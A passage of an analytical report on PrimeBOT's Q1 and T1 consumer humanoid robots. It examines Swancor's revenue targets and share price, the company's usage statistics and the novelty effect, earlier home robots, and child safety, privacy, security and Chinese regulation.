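so R is about 533 million yuan. At 17,698 yuan each without VAT, this takes about 30,000 robots. With a dealer margin of 15% it takes 35,000, unless many buyers choose the more expensive versions. The prepayments already cover about a third of the revenue, if Swancor delivers the goods in time.

PrimeBOT had built 10,000 robots by 8 November, so it needed another 20,000 in the remaining 53 days of the year, or 377 a day. Its highest published average over a fortnight is 357 a day. The factories might manage this, especially if they expand in December as planned, but a robot counts only if a customer has taken delivery of it by 31 December.

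The target is a share of total revenue, so a weaker materials business would make it slightly easier to meet. Every 100 million yuan of lost resin sales would lower the number of robots required by about 1,900.

The patent condition may be almost as difficult to meet. The robot business had applied for 67 invention patents by the end of September, about 55 of them in 2026. If only its own applications count, it needed around 45 more in the fourth quarter, compared with the 23 it filed in the third. The research condition is easier because Swancor had already spent far more than 40% of 533 million yuan.

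The targets for later years are much larger. Wei (2026), in *China's Swancor Swings to First-Half Loss, Targets Sevenfold Robot Revenue Increase*, describes the 2028 target as a sevenfold net increase, which means eight times the 2026 level. Revenue would have to rise from 533 million yuan to about 4.3 billion. At today's starting price, that would require selling about 240,000 robots a year, or fewer if software and services bring in much of the revenue.

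At the closing price of 159 yuan on 19 November, the shares in the plan were worth about 540 million yuan more than the employees would pay for them, or an average of 1.6 million yuan each. That gives them a strong reason to ship robots before the year ends. If dealers buy outright, a large December shipment to shops would count towards the target even if the shops needed months to sell the robots. The accounts contain no sign that Swancor has done this, but returns and new orders in early 2027 would help show whether fourth-quarter revenue reflected consumer demand.

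### A company worth 97 billion yuan

Investors had put a high value on the robot business long before it had a product. In early July 2025, Swancor's shares cost about 7.8 yuan. They rose by their daily limit several trading days in a row after the company announced that affiliates of AgiBot would take control by buying shares from existing owners and making an offer to other shareholders. The deal closed in November and made AgiBot's founder, Deng Taihua, Swancor's ultimate controller. On the last trading day of the year, when PrimeBOT unveiled its first robot, the shares closed at 127.37 yuan.

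Such a takeover can be a "backdoor listing", in which a private company gets onto the stock exchange by moving its business into a company that is already listed. AgiBot has always denied that this was its purpose. It says it sells robots to businesses, while PrimeBOT serves homes and individuals. The companies that bought the shares also promised not to sell them for 36 months, until the autumn of 2028.

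The production milestones moved the share price sharply. The shares rose by the maximum of 20% on 26 October, the day after the ceremony for the 5,000th robot, according to 东方财富网's *三天大涨超30%！上纬新材紧急公告* (2026). When trading resumed on Monday 9 November, after the 10,000th robot, the shares hit that limit again within 12 minutes.

| Date in 2026 | Closing price, yuan | |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | 151.57 | day after the 5,000th robot |
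| 6 November | 180.02 | last trading day before the 10,000th |
| 9 November | 216.02 | up 20%; warning of overheating in the evening |
| 10 November | 218.86 | |
| 11 November | 240.31 | company worth 96.9 billion yuan |
| 19 November | 159.00 | |

In three trading days, Swancor's market value rose by about 24 billion yuan, or 2.4 million yuan for each of the 10,000 robots, which sell for 19,999 yuan. Investors were betting on what the count implied about the next few hundred thousand. An analyst at an investment bank in Hong Kong, whom 金融界 calls Li Dan (also a pseudonym), said the market was paying for real orders and deliveries and for proof that production works. Swancor had published no figures for orders or deliveries.

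The market value also makes the enthusiasm look more widespread than it was. It is the latest share price multiplied by the total number of shares, but few of those shares are traded. At the end of September, the ten largest holders of tradable shares owned 86% of them. A fairly small number of buyers or sellers can therefore move the price a lot.

On the evening of 9 November, Swancor warned that its shares had more than doubled in a short time and might be overheated. 每日经济新闻 gives the notice's main evidence, a price-earnings ratio of 1,767.36 on 6 November, against an average of 19.57 for the chemicals industry. The ratio is a company's market value divided by its yearly profit, so if profits never grew, Swancor would take about 1,767 years to earn its market value.

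Even this is flattering. Swancor's loss for 2026 would give no meaningful ratio, so the calculation uses its profit for 2025, which was 41 million yuan:

72.6 billion ÷ 41.1 million ≈ 1,767

That profit came from a year in which Swancor sold resin and no robots. The comparison with chemical companies shows that almost all of the company's value depended on a business with no published sales. It isn't an entirely fair comparison either, because nobody was buying the shares at 180 yuan for the resin.

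The price rose for two more days after the warning. By 19 November it had fallen by a third from its closing peak and was well below its level before the 10,000th robot. The sources don't give a particular reason for the fall, and no new sales figures had come out. Neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of how many people want a robot.

### Earning from the robot after its sale

Tian Hua, Swancor's chief executive, describes three kinds of income from a personal robot: the sale of the machine, subscriptions to content and apps, and related services. 胡 quotes Tian as saying that the robot will be an entrance to AI, but that the bigger future lies in content and applications. At the launch, PrimeBOT presented a skill store, PrimeStore, and a creative workshop, PrimeHub. It also named companies that would provide services, including the audio platform Ximalaya, QQ Music, the health service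 JD Health and the travel agency Ctrip.

The model is familiar from game consoles and phones. A company can accept a small profit on the hardware if the owner later buys games or apps, and each new owner makes the platform more attractive to developers. This would suit PrimeBOT, whose price appears to leave little profit per robot.

In the half-year report, Swancor offers a theory of why people would keep paying. It divides demand for consumer robots into three "curves". The first is curiosity, when the robot gives its owner one burst of dopamine and is mainly good for shows. The second is content, when new games, lessons and other material provide repeated bursts. In the third, the owner values the robot for what it does and becomes attached to it. Swancor put the industry in the middle of the curiosity stage, with the content stage beginning to form, and said that PrimeBOT was aiming for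 content and attachment. So by Swancor's own account, most of the demand that would support subscriptions hadn't yet developed.

The amounts per robot are also small. Suppose an owner pays 30 yuan a month, about what many Chinese music and video subscriptions cost. If half the owners of the first 10,000 robots subscribe, PrimeBOT takes in 1.8 million yuan a year. To match the 360 million yuan it spent on robot research in nine months, it would need a million subscribers for a year, even if it kept all the money. It wouldn't keep all of it, because the music comes from QQ Music and the audiobooks come from Ximalaya.

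A higher price could change this. Parents in China spend a lot on education and might pay several hundred yuan a month for a robot that improved their child's English or schoolwork. PrimeBOT could also earn income from schools, or from commissions on skills that outside developers sell.

For the next few years, subscriptions can therefore add only a little to hardware sales, unless PrimeBOT finds a service that families value much more than music. Subscription income also depends on owners continuing to use their robots, since they can cancel after a month. PrimeBOT keeps the money from a robot sale once the return period has passed, even if the household stops using the robot.

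## Whether owners keep using the robots

PrimeBOT's own figures suggest that hardly anyone has stopped. Liu Dongfang gave four of them on 8 November, and 第一财经 reported them without definitions.

| PrimeBOT's figure | What such a figure usually means | What PrimeBOT left open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 98% active each month | share of robots that somebody used at least once in 30 days | which robots it is a share of, and what counts as active |
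| Daily peak of over 40% online | share connected at the busiest moment of an average day | whether standby counts |
| Three hours online a day | average connected time per robot | whether robots that stayed off count as zero |
| Over 100 interactions a day | questions, commands or touches per user | what counts as one interaction |

These numbers would be excellent for almost any gadget, but no customer had owned a robot for more than 39 days on 8 November, because the first buyers received theirs on 1 October.

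### 98% of which robots?

The 98% can't be a share of the 10,000 robots made. If it were, at most 200 robots would be idle. The factories were making more than 200 a day, so most of the robots built that weekend would already have to be unboxed and running.

The figure for continued use could be a share of the robots delivered or of those activated, meaning that an owner has switched the robot on and registered it. The second is more likely, because PrimeBOT's servers can count activated robots automatically. A robot put away as a future gift has been delivered but not activated. The same is true of a dealer's unsold stock, if PrimeBOT counts deliveries to dealers.

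Liu's percentages would be the same whether owners had activated 3,000 robots or 9,000.

| | 3,000 activated | 9,000 activated |
|---|---|---|
| Active during the month (98%) | 2,940 | 8,820 |
| Idle all month | 60 | 180 |
| Online at the daily peak (40%) | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Active robots as a share of the 10,000 made | 29% | 88% |

With 3,000 activated, most of the 10,000 robots are still in warehouses, vans and shops. With 9,000, PrimeBOT has a popular product.

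Excluding returned robots could also inflate the percentage, because it removes the least satisfied households from the calculation. Suppose 1,000 households receive a robot and 150 send it back. If PrimeBOT leaves out those 150 and 833 of the other 850 robots are active, the monthly figure is 98%, but only 83% of the households that received a robot are still using one.

### Why the monthly figure had to be high

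Setting up a robot counts as using it, so every robot activated on or after 10 October counts as active in the 30 days to 8 November, even if its owner put it away the same evening. Only robots activated from 1 to 9 October could have been idle for the whole period.

If e is the share of all activated robots that date from those nine days, and s is the share of their owners who have since stopped, then:

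monthly active share = 1 − e × s

If e is 10%, the result is 98% even if a fifth of the earliest owners have given up. If e is 5%, the result is still 98% even if two-fifths of them have. PrimeBOT was making few robots at the start of October, so e may well have been small. Almost nobody may also have given up, but a figure of 98% would be weak evidence for that.

The calculation changes if PrimeBOT included robots from its trials. The company says more than 1,200 households tested its robots and sent in 35,000 suggestions, according to 机器最前线. If those households still had their robots in November and PrimeBOT counted those robots, many more would have been old enough to fail the test, and 98% would be more impressive.

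### Online is not the same as in use

A robot is online whenever it is connected to the company's servers, whether it is dancing or standing idle until somebody says its wake phrase. A smart speaker likewise stays online 24 hours a day, even if nobody has spoken to it for weeks.

Three hours a day is too short for a device left on permanently, so most owners probably switch the robot on deliberately. If that use were spread evenly around the clock, 12.5% of robots would be online at any moment. The peak of over 40% also suggests deliberate use, because it means that many owners switch on at the same time, presumably after school or in the evening.

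However, a T1's battery also lasts about three hours, so a robot that someone wakes, plays with for ten minutes and leaves standing until the battery runs down would add about three hours to the total. If PrimeBOT averages only the robots that went online that day, and half of all robots stayed off, the average for all robots is an hour and a half.

Interactions are closer to actual use. Someone who speaks to the robot every ten seconds reaches 100 interactions in less than 17 minutes, and someone steering it by remote control might take less time. Seventeen minutes a day would be respectable use for a toy, though it sounds much less impressive than 100 interactions. DoNews reports the interactions and the three hours only for the Q1, so the figures may not apply to T1 owners.

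A few very busy robots can also raise the average. Suppose 5 of every 100 owners are developers, each running programs that log 1,500 interactions a day, and the other 95 owners log 27 each. The average would be just over 100 a day, although the typical owner logs 27.

The worry that some owners will stop using their robots is realistic because the early buyers are a mixed group. *双11机器人卖爆了？* (汤, 2026), an article on robot sales during China's November shopping festival, describes consumer buyers of humanoids as mostly enthusiasts, developers, short-video makers and training schools. A school may use its robot in lessons all day, while a video maker may use one intensively for a week and then need something new to film.

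The most useful missing figure is the share of robots that somebody uses on an average day. If all the percentages refer to the same robots, that share could be anywhere from 40%, the proportion online at the peak, to 98%. If it is 40%, the same owners might be using their robots every day while most of the others have tried theirs only once.

If Liu's data ran up to the day of the announcement, they may also include a small, temporary rise in activity from the software update of 6 November. A robot has to go online to install the update, and news of its 50 changes gives owners a reason to get the robot out again.

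### The novelty effect

People use a new device heavily at first, partly because they enjoy finding out what it does. Researchers call this the novelty effect. Once owners have seen a robot's dances and heard its jokes, they keep using it only if it is still useful or fun. 财经故事荟 considers the most dangerous pattern in consumer electronics to be frequent use for a few weeks, then a rapid decline, until the device is a useless ornament in the living room.

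A company whose sales are growing quickly can easily miss the decline, because new owners keep joining the average. To see how, suppose every owner uses the robot for 4.5 hours a day in the first week and half as much in each week after that. Suppose also that twice as many people receive a robot each week as in the week before. (PrimeBOT's stated daily capacity doubled about every eight days in October.) After five weeks, the owners look like this:

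| Week of ownership | Share of owners | Hours of use a day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 4.5 |
| Second | 26% | 2.3 |
| Third | 13% | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 6% | 0.6 |
| Fifth | 3% | 0.3 |

Average use is 3.1 hours a day, almost the same as PrimeBOT's figure, even though every owner is rapidly losing interest. If sales then stopped, the average would fall to about 12 minutes within four weeks.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real owners may behave differently. Households that used their robots for a steady three hours a day would produce the same average. Five weeks of pooled data can't distinguish the two cases, but figures for the October buyers alone would help.

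The researcher Wang Nan made a similar point in 金融界, warning that the statistics covered only about a month and a limited sample. If owners had activated their robots at a steady rate from 1 October, the average robot would have been in use for only 19 days. Production sped up, so the true average was probably lower.

### Six months with a robot

Longer studies of robots in homes are rare, because researchers have to supply the robots and keep visiting or questioning the households. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months. The robot, called Karotz, was shaped like a rabbit and could talk and move its ears but not walk. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews to collect people's stated reasons for refusing to use the robot or giving it up.

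They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over, but has to do something relevant to their lives for them to keep using it. This supports PrimeBOT's decision to start with fun, but only as a first step. It also suggests that owners' enthusiasm in the first month is a poor guide to whether they will still be using the robot in the sixth. A walking Q1 that can learn new skills may hold people's interest longer than a plastic rabbit, though this is only a hope.

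*Improving Social Skills in Children with ASD Using a Long-Term, In-Home Social Robot* (2018) describes a more encouraging result. Brian Scassellati and colleagues gave robots to the families of 12 autistic children for a month. Each child played social games with the robot and a carer for half an hour a day, and the software adjusted the difficulty. The children stayed engaged throughout and got better at sharing attention with other people.

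So a robot can remain interesting for a month when it has a definite job and fresh material at the right level. But these families had agreed to a daily programme, unlike someone who simply buys a robot. If the result applies to the Q1 at all, it applies more to the English lessons and programming courses than to the dances.

### What happened to Jibo, Kuri, Vector and Pepper

Several home robots were warmly received but soon failed. 机器最前线 lists Jibo, a talking tabletop robot whose servers were shut down; Kuri, a small wheeled robot that its maker discontinued; and Vector, whose maker, Anki, went out of business. According to the article, all three failed because people had no continuing reason in their daily lives to switch them on.

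Owners' boredom is a plausible explanation for the failure of Jibo, which cost much more than a smart speaker and did less. It doesn't explain the failure of Kuri, because Mayfield Robotics ended the project in 2018 and refunded pre-orders before most customers could have grown bored with the robot. Anki collapsed in 2019 after a funding deal fell through, which can happen to a robot company whether or not owners like its product.

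SoftBank began selling Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, to Japanese consumers in June 2015, and the first 1,000 sold out within a minute. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had stopped production the year before, after making about 27,000. PrimeBOT could pass that total within months, but that wouldn't show whether households want to live with its robots.

Even owners who use their robot every day lose much of what it can do when the company shuts down its servers, as happened with Jibo. Q1 owners similarly depend on PrimeBOT and on outside services such as Tencent's WorkBuddy, though a Q1 Explorer might remain usable if PrimeBOT closed, because its owner can reprogram it.

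### Returned, resold or left in a corner

A salesman with more than ten years in the business told 易 that consumer robots have long had high return rates. He said buyers find the robot less clever than they expected or lose interest after a while. Many who miss the return deadline, he added, just stop using it.

This salesman sold other kinds of robots and gave no percentages, so the remark can't be turned into an estimate for the Q1. 易 expects the price to make disappointment worse, since a family that spends 20,000 yuan will want a robot that keeps getting cleverer. But the price could also make owners more likely to keep using the robot, because people think harder before spending that much and may feel obliged to get some use out of it afterwards.

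PrimeBOT doesn't appear to have published a return rate. Any such rate would depend partly on the terms of sale. UBTECH opened pre-orders for its U1 Pro without the usual seven-day right of return, according to 看看新闻's *17万买聊天机器人？* (2026), and a company that refuses such returns can report a low rate even if buyers are unhappy. Even with the seven days, a low return rate would mainly show that the robot works and resembles its advertising, because most people take longer than a week to lose interest.

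Second-hand sales would show some of the disappointment that comes later. 封面新闻's *年轻人减肥图景* (2026) reports data from the resale site Xianyu (闲鱼), where owners listed about 6.73 million fitness and weight-loss products in a year. Products bought in big sales tended to appear there after 33 days. Robots are different products, but people buy them, like exercise bikes, partly for the life they imagine having with them. On the same schedule, robots bought on 11 November would begin appearing around 14 December.

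Many idle robots would still not appear in resale listings. Owners may keep a robot because their child is attached to it, or because cheaper models have reduced its resale value, as has already happened with professional machines. Prototypes that cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan in 2024 and 2025 now sell for 30,000 to 60,000 yuan, according to 观潮新消费's *“不想打工”的人形机器人，在仓库里吃灰* (2026).

That article also describes humanoids that companies rent out for performances. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that these robots sit idle between bookings and that many run on fewer than ten days a month. This is because bookings are scarce, rather than because owners get bored, so it doesn't show whether families will keep using their robots. But a robot used on only nine days a month would still count as "active" in PrimeBOT's monthly figure.

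### The hundredth day

Peng Zhihui said in Kunshan that amazing a user the first time is no longer difficult, DoNews reports. He said the real challenge is the hundredth day, when the robot should still be creating new habits instead of gathering dust in a storeroom. That is a harder test than any of the published figures, and the first buyers will reach their hundredth day on 8 January 2027.

Liu described some early habits among owners. One father bought a Q1 to take on outings with his daughter, then found that she also liked to chat with it and ask it questions while doing her homework. A developer had created an AI character called Taibai (太白) that existed only on a phone, and connected it to a Q1 so that they could talk face to face. Another owner dressed theirs as a pirate captain. These examples, and the Beijing student who built a homework system around a Q1, show that some people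 have found uses PrimeBOT didn't plan.

The company chose the examples, and none can be much more than five weeks old. The developer and the student also have skills that most families lack. The father's story is the most promising for a mass market, because it needed no programming and the robot became part of the girl's daily homework, which she will still have to do when the robot is no longer new.

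PrimeBOT mainly tries to keep owners from getting bored by regularly adding new things to do with the robots. According to 今日热点网's *未来5年投入10亿元！启元机器人共建消费级机器人生态* (2026), a promotional article, the company plans to spend 1 billion yuan over five years on developers and other partners, and hopes to attract more than 100,000 developers and offer more than 10,000 apps. It has also announced joint laboratories and training platforms with universities including Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang. Ten thousand apps in five years is about 167 a month, slightly more than the roughly 100 new skills a month the company reported in September.

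Developers may be harder to keep than to attract. 财经故事荟 points to Apple's Vision Pro headset, which had plenty of apps when it went on sale in early 2024. The research firm Appfigures found that releases of new apps soon slowed sharply, with only one app made exclusively for the headset appearing in the last week of March. Apple had far more developers and money than PrimeBOT. If robot owners lose interest, developers have less reason to write new skills, and more owners will lose interest as fewer skills appear.

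PrimeBOT could settle much of this with data it almost certainly has. It would need to publish the number of activated robots and follow each month's buyers separately, instead of mixing new owners with old ones. For the October buyers, the key figure would be:

use after 90 days = robots still in use around day 90 ÷ all robots activated in October, including any returned since

A robot should count as "in use" if someone spoke to it, moved it or ran a program on it on several days that week. If 70% of the October robots met that definition, it would be hard to keep calling the Q1 a novelty. If 15% did, the 98% would mostly be a result of timing.

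Return rates would also show how many households gave up early, and paid subscriptions, excluding free trials, would show how many owners value the robot enough to keep paying for it. The first customers reach day 90 on 29 December. The 1,200 test households started earlier, so if they kept their robots, PrimeBOT may already know how many still use them.

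## Safety and privacy in homes with children

Shop staff in Shenzhen told 易 that children were PrimeBOT's first target users. The Q1 is 88 centimetres tall, partly to put it at eye level with a standing child. It is about as tall as a two-year-old, but its weight of 15 kilograms is closer to that of a three- or four-year-old. It moves under its own power, sees and hears what happens around it, and connects to other companies' AI services. Parents therefore have to think about injuries, recordings and what the robot says to their child.

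### Protecting the person before the robot

The most obvious danger is that the robot falls on a child. If a stiff pole of the Q1's height topples, its top hits the floor at about five metres a second, or 18 kilometres an hour. A robot whose knees fold lands somewhat more slowly, but it could still hit a toddler sitting nearby hard.

A robot can make a fall worse by trying to stay upright, because it may throw out an arm or keep kicking on the floor. Liu Dongfang told the visitors in Kunshan that the Q1 doesn't struggle much when it falls, so that it won't hit people nearby, DoNews reports. He said the principle is to protect the person first, not the robot. However, a robot that makes less effort to catch itself probably breaks more often.

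When somebody lifts the Q1, its joints release and its legs hang limp. The launch article, 中华网's *开启“机器人进家庭“时代！全球首个个人机器人启元Q1正式开售！* (2026), adds that the robot moves along with a person who holds its hand and, while moving, monitors its surroundings to avoid hitting anyone. The lifting response is difficult because both a lift and a stumble take weight off the feet, and a robot that mistakes a stumble for a lift will collapse. PrimeBOT hasn't published how often this happens.

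Joints can also trap fingers, since an elbow closes like a door hinge. PrimeBOT uses soft material at some joints, gives the Q1 a silicone skin and avoids sharp edges. Unlike force control, which makes a joint yield on contact, padding still works if the software fails.

But owners can undo much of this when they print new shells or edit the robot's movements, and they can share both with other owners. PrimeBOT's design platform automatically checks whether a shell can be printed, according to 中华网's *启元机器人PrimeFLOW，以“平台+生态”重构人机关系* (2026), but the article describes no check for sharp edges or small parts that a toddler could swallow. On the Explorer version, a mistake in an owner's joint-control program could also remove some of the protection.

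### Three certificates

On 24 November, 东方财富网 reported that both robots had recently passed three certifications. 紫牛新闻's *接轨国际规范，启元 Q1、启元T1 获全球首张 UL3300 人形机器人认证* (2026) gives more detail.

| Certification | What it is | What the reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| CR | China's robot certification, which government bodies launched in 2016 | no list of tests |
| CE | conformity with EU rules, required for sale there | TÜV Rheinland tested mechanical safety, functional safety, cybersecurity and protection of private data |
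| UL 3300 | a North American safety standard | covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots |

Functional safety means that the robot stays safe when something inside it, such as a joint sensor, fails. The certificates are the best evidence so far that the robots are reasonably safe, because outside engineers examined the robots. PrimeBOT says no humanoid had received a UL 3300 certificate before.

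Neither article gives test results, such as how hard a closing joint presses on a finger. The announcement came almost eight weeks after the first deliveries. The testing may have finished earlier, but most of the first 10,000 robots had probably left the factory before buyers could have known about the tests.

Standards for personal care robots and for toys also seem relevant. Under ISO 13482, the main international standard for personal care robots, the maker should identify hazards and remove them through design where possible, then add protective functions, and only then rely on warnings. The original 2014 version excludes robot toys. Toy standards in China and the EU cover products meant for play by children under 14 and include requirements on small parts, sharp edges and batteries, among other things.

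PrimeBOT markets the Q1 as both a designer toy and an experimental platform for developers. Its November announcement mentions neither ISO 13482 nor a toy standard. The engineers may have used parts of either standard in their tests, but PrimeBOT hasn't announced a certificate for either.

Older safety rules also suit walking robots poorly. The usual last resort for a dangerous machine is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot then falls over. China is still working out what to require instead. 中国国际科技促进会's *应用于生活支援场景的服务机器人 安全设计规范* (2025) sets out mechanical safety requirements for service robots, but it is a "group standard", a voluntary document from an association. The industry ministry has since issued a 2026 framework of standards for humanoids and embodied AI that covers physical safety and liability, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026).

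### What the robot remembers

The Q1 keeps six kinds of memory: identity, relationships, preferences, settings, behaviour and boundaries. It is supposed to learn who lives in the house and what each person likes. It also measures heart rate through a handshake, which adds health data. 智东西 reports that two robots can become "friends", as children's smartwatches do, and their owners can then talk through them.

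According to 中华网, PrimeBOT promised at the launch that the robot would mask sensitive personal information locally, keep its privacy permissions off by default, and tell the user before using them. It also said that profiles and memories would stay on the robot, which could recognise people and recall past interactions without an internet connection.

Although the robot stores its memories locally, Youdao's English practice and ByteDance's homework help presumably send those companies a recording, a transcript or a photograph of the worksheet. The launch article doesn't specify which, or how long anyone keeps it. PrimeBOT's usage figures also suggest that the robots send the company at least a log of when people use them.

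A privacy policy should answer these questions, but PrimeBOT doesn't appear to have published one for the Q1 or T1 on the open web. Buyers may well see one in the app. The lack of a public policy is odd because China's Personal Information Protection Law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, and requires companies to get a parent's consent and set special rules for handling it. PrimeBOT should already have such rules and could publish them.

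Other robot companies publish privacy policies that cover children. UBTECH's *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy* (2026) has sections on children, on sharing data and on sending it abroad. Mozilla's *Ubtech Jimu Robot Kits* (2021) describes hours spent looking for a policy that covered the app for UBTECH's robot kits. AgiBot, which is related to PrimeBOT, has a section on minors in its *LinkSoul Platform Privacy Policy* (2026), but that policy is for AgiBot's own platform.

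Consent is also harder in a home than on a phone. If a classmate visits, the robot may see and hear a child whose parents have not consented. On 30 October, PrimeBOT released a white paper on safety, security and privacy with East China Normal University and a Shanghai science foundation. 中金在线 reports that the paper discusses homes with several people and the limits of what each person can authorise, and recommends that users be able to notice, understand, authorise and control what the robot does. As 中金在线 describes it, the paper is a design framework for the industry and contains no specific commitments about the Q1.

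师天浩观察 cites a survey of 4,890 people by Chiba University in Japan, in which 80% said they would give health data to medical institutions but only 40% to 50% said they would give it to robot companies.

### "Every use"

浦东观察's *从“全球首发”到“首批交付”* (2026) reports that when the first customers collected their robots on 1 October, Peng Zhihui said the company would keep learning from every use and piece of feedback to make the robots cleverer. In Kunshan he told visitors that collecting data on physical behaviour had only just begun, and that robots need to perceive and interact in real surroundings to build up that data. DoNews presents this as one of PrimeBOT's reasons for wanting robots in homes.

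"Learning from every use" could mean that engineers read complaints and count which functions are popular, or that the company trains models on video from living rooms. These are very different things to ask of a family, partly because a recording is easy to delete but its influence on a trained model is hard to remove. PrimeBOT hasn't said publicly which it means, or whether owners can refuse training and keep the other functions.

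The company would have good reason to want the recordings. According to 师天浩观察, Nie Kaixuan, who heads the robotics company Songying, estimates that a model able to cope with homes needs trillions of pieces of data, which would take over a century to collect at the current rate. Li Xiang, who leads model training at another home robot company, says existing data contain only successes, while reinforcement learning also needs failures. Recordings from a thousand family homes would include many failures.

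PrimeBOT can also teach a robot tasks such as folding laundry without filming its customers. Its HIL-UMI method collects demonstrations from people without using a real robot. While a person works, the system compares each action with the model's prediction, which shows where the model is weak. PrimeBOT's Gao Quanzhong said this made data collection 5.63 times as efficient as traditional methods, 中金在线 reports. But recordings of a robot following a real child around a cluttered flat would be harder to replace.

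Asking for permission once, when the owner first switches the robot on, seems poorly suited to data that the company may reuse for years. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（一）* (陈文昊, 原舒仪 and 李诗, 2026) describes a loop in which data shape the model, the model moves the robot, and the results of the movement become new training data. *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理* (李智 and 陈盈盈, 2025) argues that ordinary controls over personal information work badly for such machines and proposes permissions that users can change during use.

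A planned Chinese group standard on robot users' privacy, with special protection for children and older people, may eventually help. The project was approved on 17 June 2026 after five rounds of drafting. Zhi Tingrong of Jinan University wanted the standard to ban terms that make a robot unusable unless the owner agrees to everything, according to 财经网's *中国首个机器人用户隐私保护团体标准正式立项* (2026). Noetix, the maker of Bumi, is helping to draft it. The article doesn't name PrimeBOT, but it lists only a few of the more than 40 organisations involved.

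### Break-ins at other companies' robots

A privacy policy does not stop someone from breaking into a robot. *Towards a Secure Network Architecture for Social Robots*, by Donadel, Soldà and colleagues, describes social robots as attractive targets because they are highly connected and handle sensitive data. It adds that researchers have paid more attention to individual robots than to the networks behind them. *具身智能安全：内涵及治理*, by 陆炫存 and colleagues (2025), points out that a break-in can also be physically dangerous, because attackers may be able to control the robot's body as well as read its files.

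Researchers have found serious security flaws in several consumer robots. In 2024 the security company Kaspersky found that a stranger could have video-called a child through an educational toy robot without the parents' knowledge. The manufacturer fixed the flaws after Kaspersky reported them. The same year, Dennis Giese and a fellow researcher showed that they could take over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers by Bluetooth and access their cameras and microphones. Ecovacs first told customers not to worry too much, then promised fixes.

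In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that an attacker could take full control of several models of Unitree walking robots through the Bluetooth function used to connect them to Wi-Fi. An infected robot could then infect others within range. The researchers published the flaw after Unitree stopped answering them, and Unitree soon announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

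None of this shows that the Q1 or T1 has similar flaws. TÜV Rheinland tested the cybersecurity of both, which is encouraging, but independent researchers often find problems that a certification test misses. The T1's new remote video calls are an obvious feature for them to test. PrimeBOT could tell buyers how many years of security updates they will get, which matters for a robot that a family might keep until the child is a teenager.

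### Friends that give wrong answers

A Chinese national survey cited by 方, 吴 and 杨 (2026) found that 25.3% of minors interact with AI or virtual assistants. The American organisation Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. A third had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a person. These teenagers mostly used chatbots on screens, and the survey can't show whether the chatbots helped or harmed them.

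A body may make a robot more persuasive. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked 43 children aged seven to nine to compare the lengths of lines, a task with an obvious right answer. Alone, the children got 87% right. When three small humanoids sat with them and gave wrong answers, their score fell to 75%, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answers. Adults didn't follow the robots. The experiment was short and used three robots, so it doesn't show how a single Q1 would influence a child over months. It is still a reason to care whether a robot that helps with homework gives correct answers.

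Children may also tell a robot things they wouldn't type into an app. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged nine to fifteen spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that researchers secretly controlled. Most children thought it had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with a secret. A Q1 that stores information about relationships and preferences could also store the secrets children tell it.

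PrimeBOT wants this kind of bond and lets owners set how strongly the robot expresses emotion. The company hasn't published a study of how children respond to the Q1.

### Is the Q1 an AI companion in law?

China now regulates services designed to form emotional bonds with users. The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued interim measures on human-like AI on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The measures require safety assessments and steps against addiction, with extra protection for minors and older people (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Services may not give minors content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits (China Daily, *New rules on AI set to protect minors*, 2026).

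Whether the measures apply to the Q1 depends on how they define the services they cover. In the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a natural person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published for comment in December 2025 was broader, covering "products or services" and any emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins note that the final text leaves out services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as automated customer service.

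English practice and homework help probably fall outside the rules when a child uses them alone. A robot with a stable personality, a memory of the family and adjustable emotions seems much closer to what the regulators meant to cover. PrimeBOT hasn't announced whether it treats the Q1 as a covered service.

It is also unclear who would be responsible, because PrimeBOT makes the body and the character settings, but a partner company may supply the robot's words, and an outside developer can add a character of their own. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for not making clear who is regulated, and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

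Other rules fill some of the gaps. A voluntary standard from 中国网络空间安全协会, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), has applied to generative AI services for minors since 1 December 2025. A ByteDance company helped draft it. 段 and colleagues also describe draft rules on digital virtual humans, which may matter more for a character in an app than for the robot.

The Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, in force since 2024, impose duties on companies that make or sell smart devices as well as on online services. A robot that goes online and runs apps probably counts as such a device. If so, PrimeBOT and its franchised shops must publish a convenient way to complain and handle complaints promptly, whether or not the Q1 is legally a companion.

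## How 10,000 compares with other robot makers and with China's total

Zhang treats PrimeBOT's 10,000 robots as evidence about China as a whole, so the number should be compared with other companies' output. It is large for the humanoid industry, where no company shipped 10,000 robots in the first half of 2026, according to the main market researchers' estimates. Makers of simpler robots, however, passed that number long ago.

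| Company | Type of robot | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeBOT | Q1 and T1 | 10,000 made by 8 November 2026 |
| AgiBot | humanoids of several sizes, on legs or wheels | 20,000 made by September 2026 |
| Unitree | two-legged humanoids | about 11,000 made by early June 2026 |
| UBTECH | industrial humanoids | capacity of 10,000 a year at its Liuzhou plant |
| Pudu | delivery and cleaning robots | 100,000 made by June 2025 |
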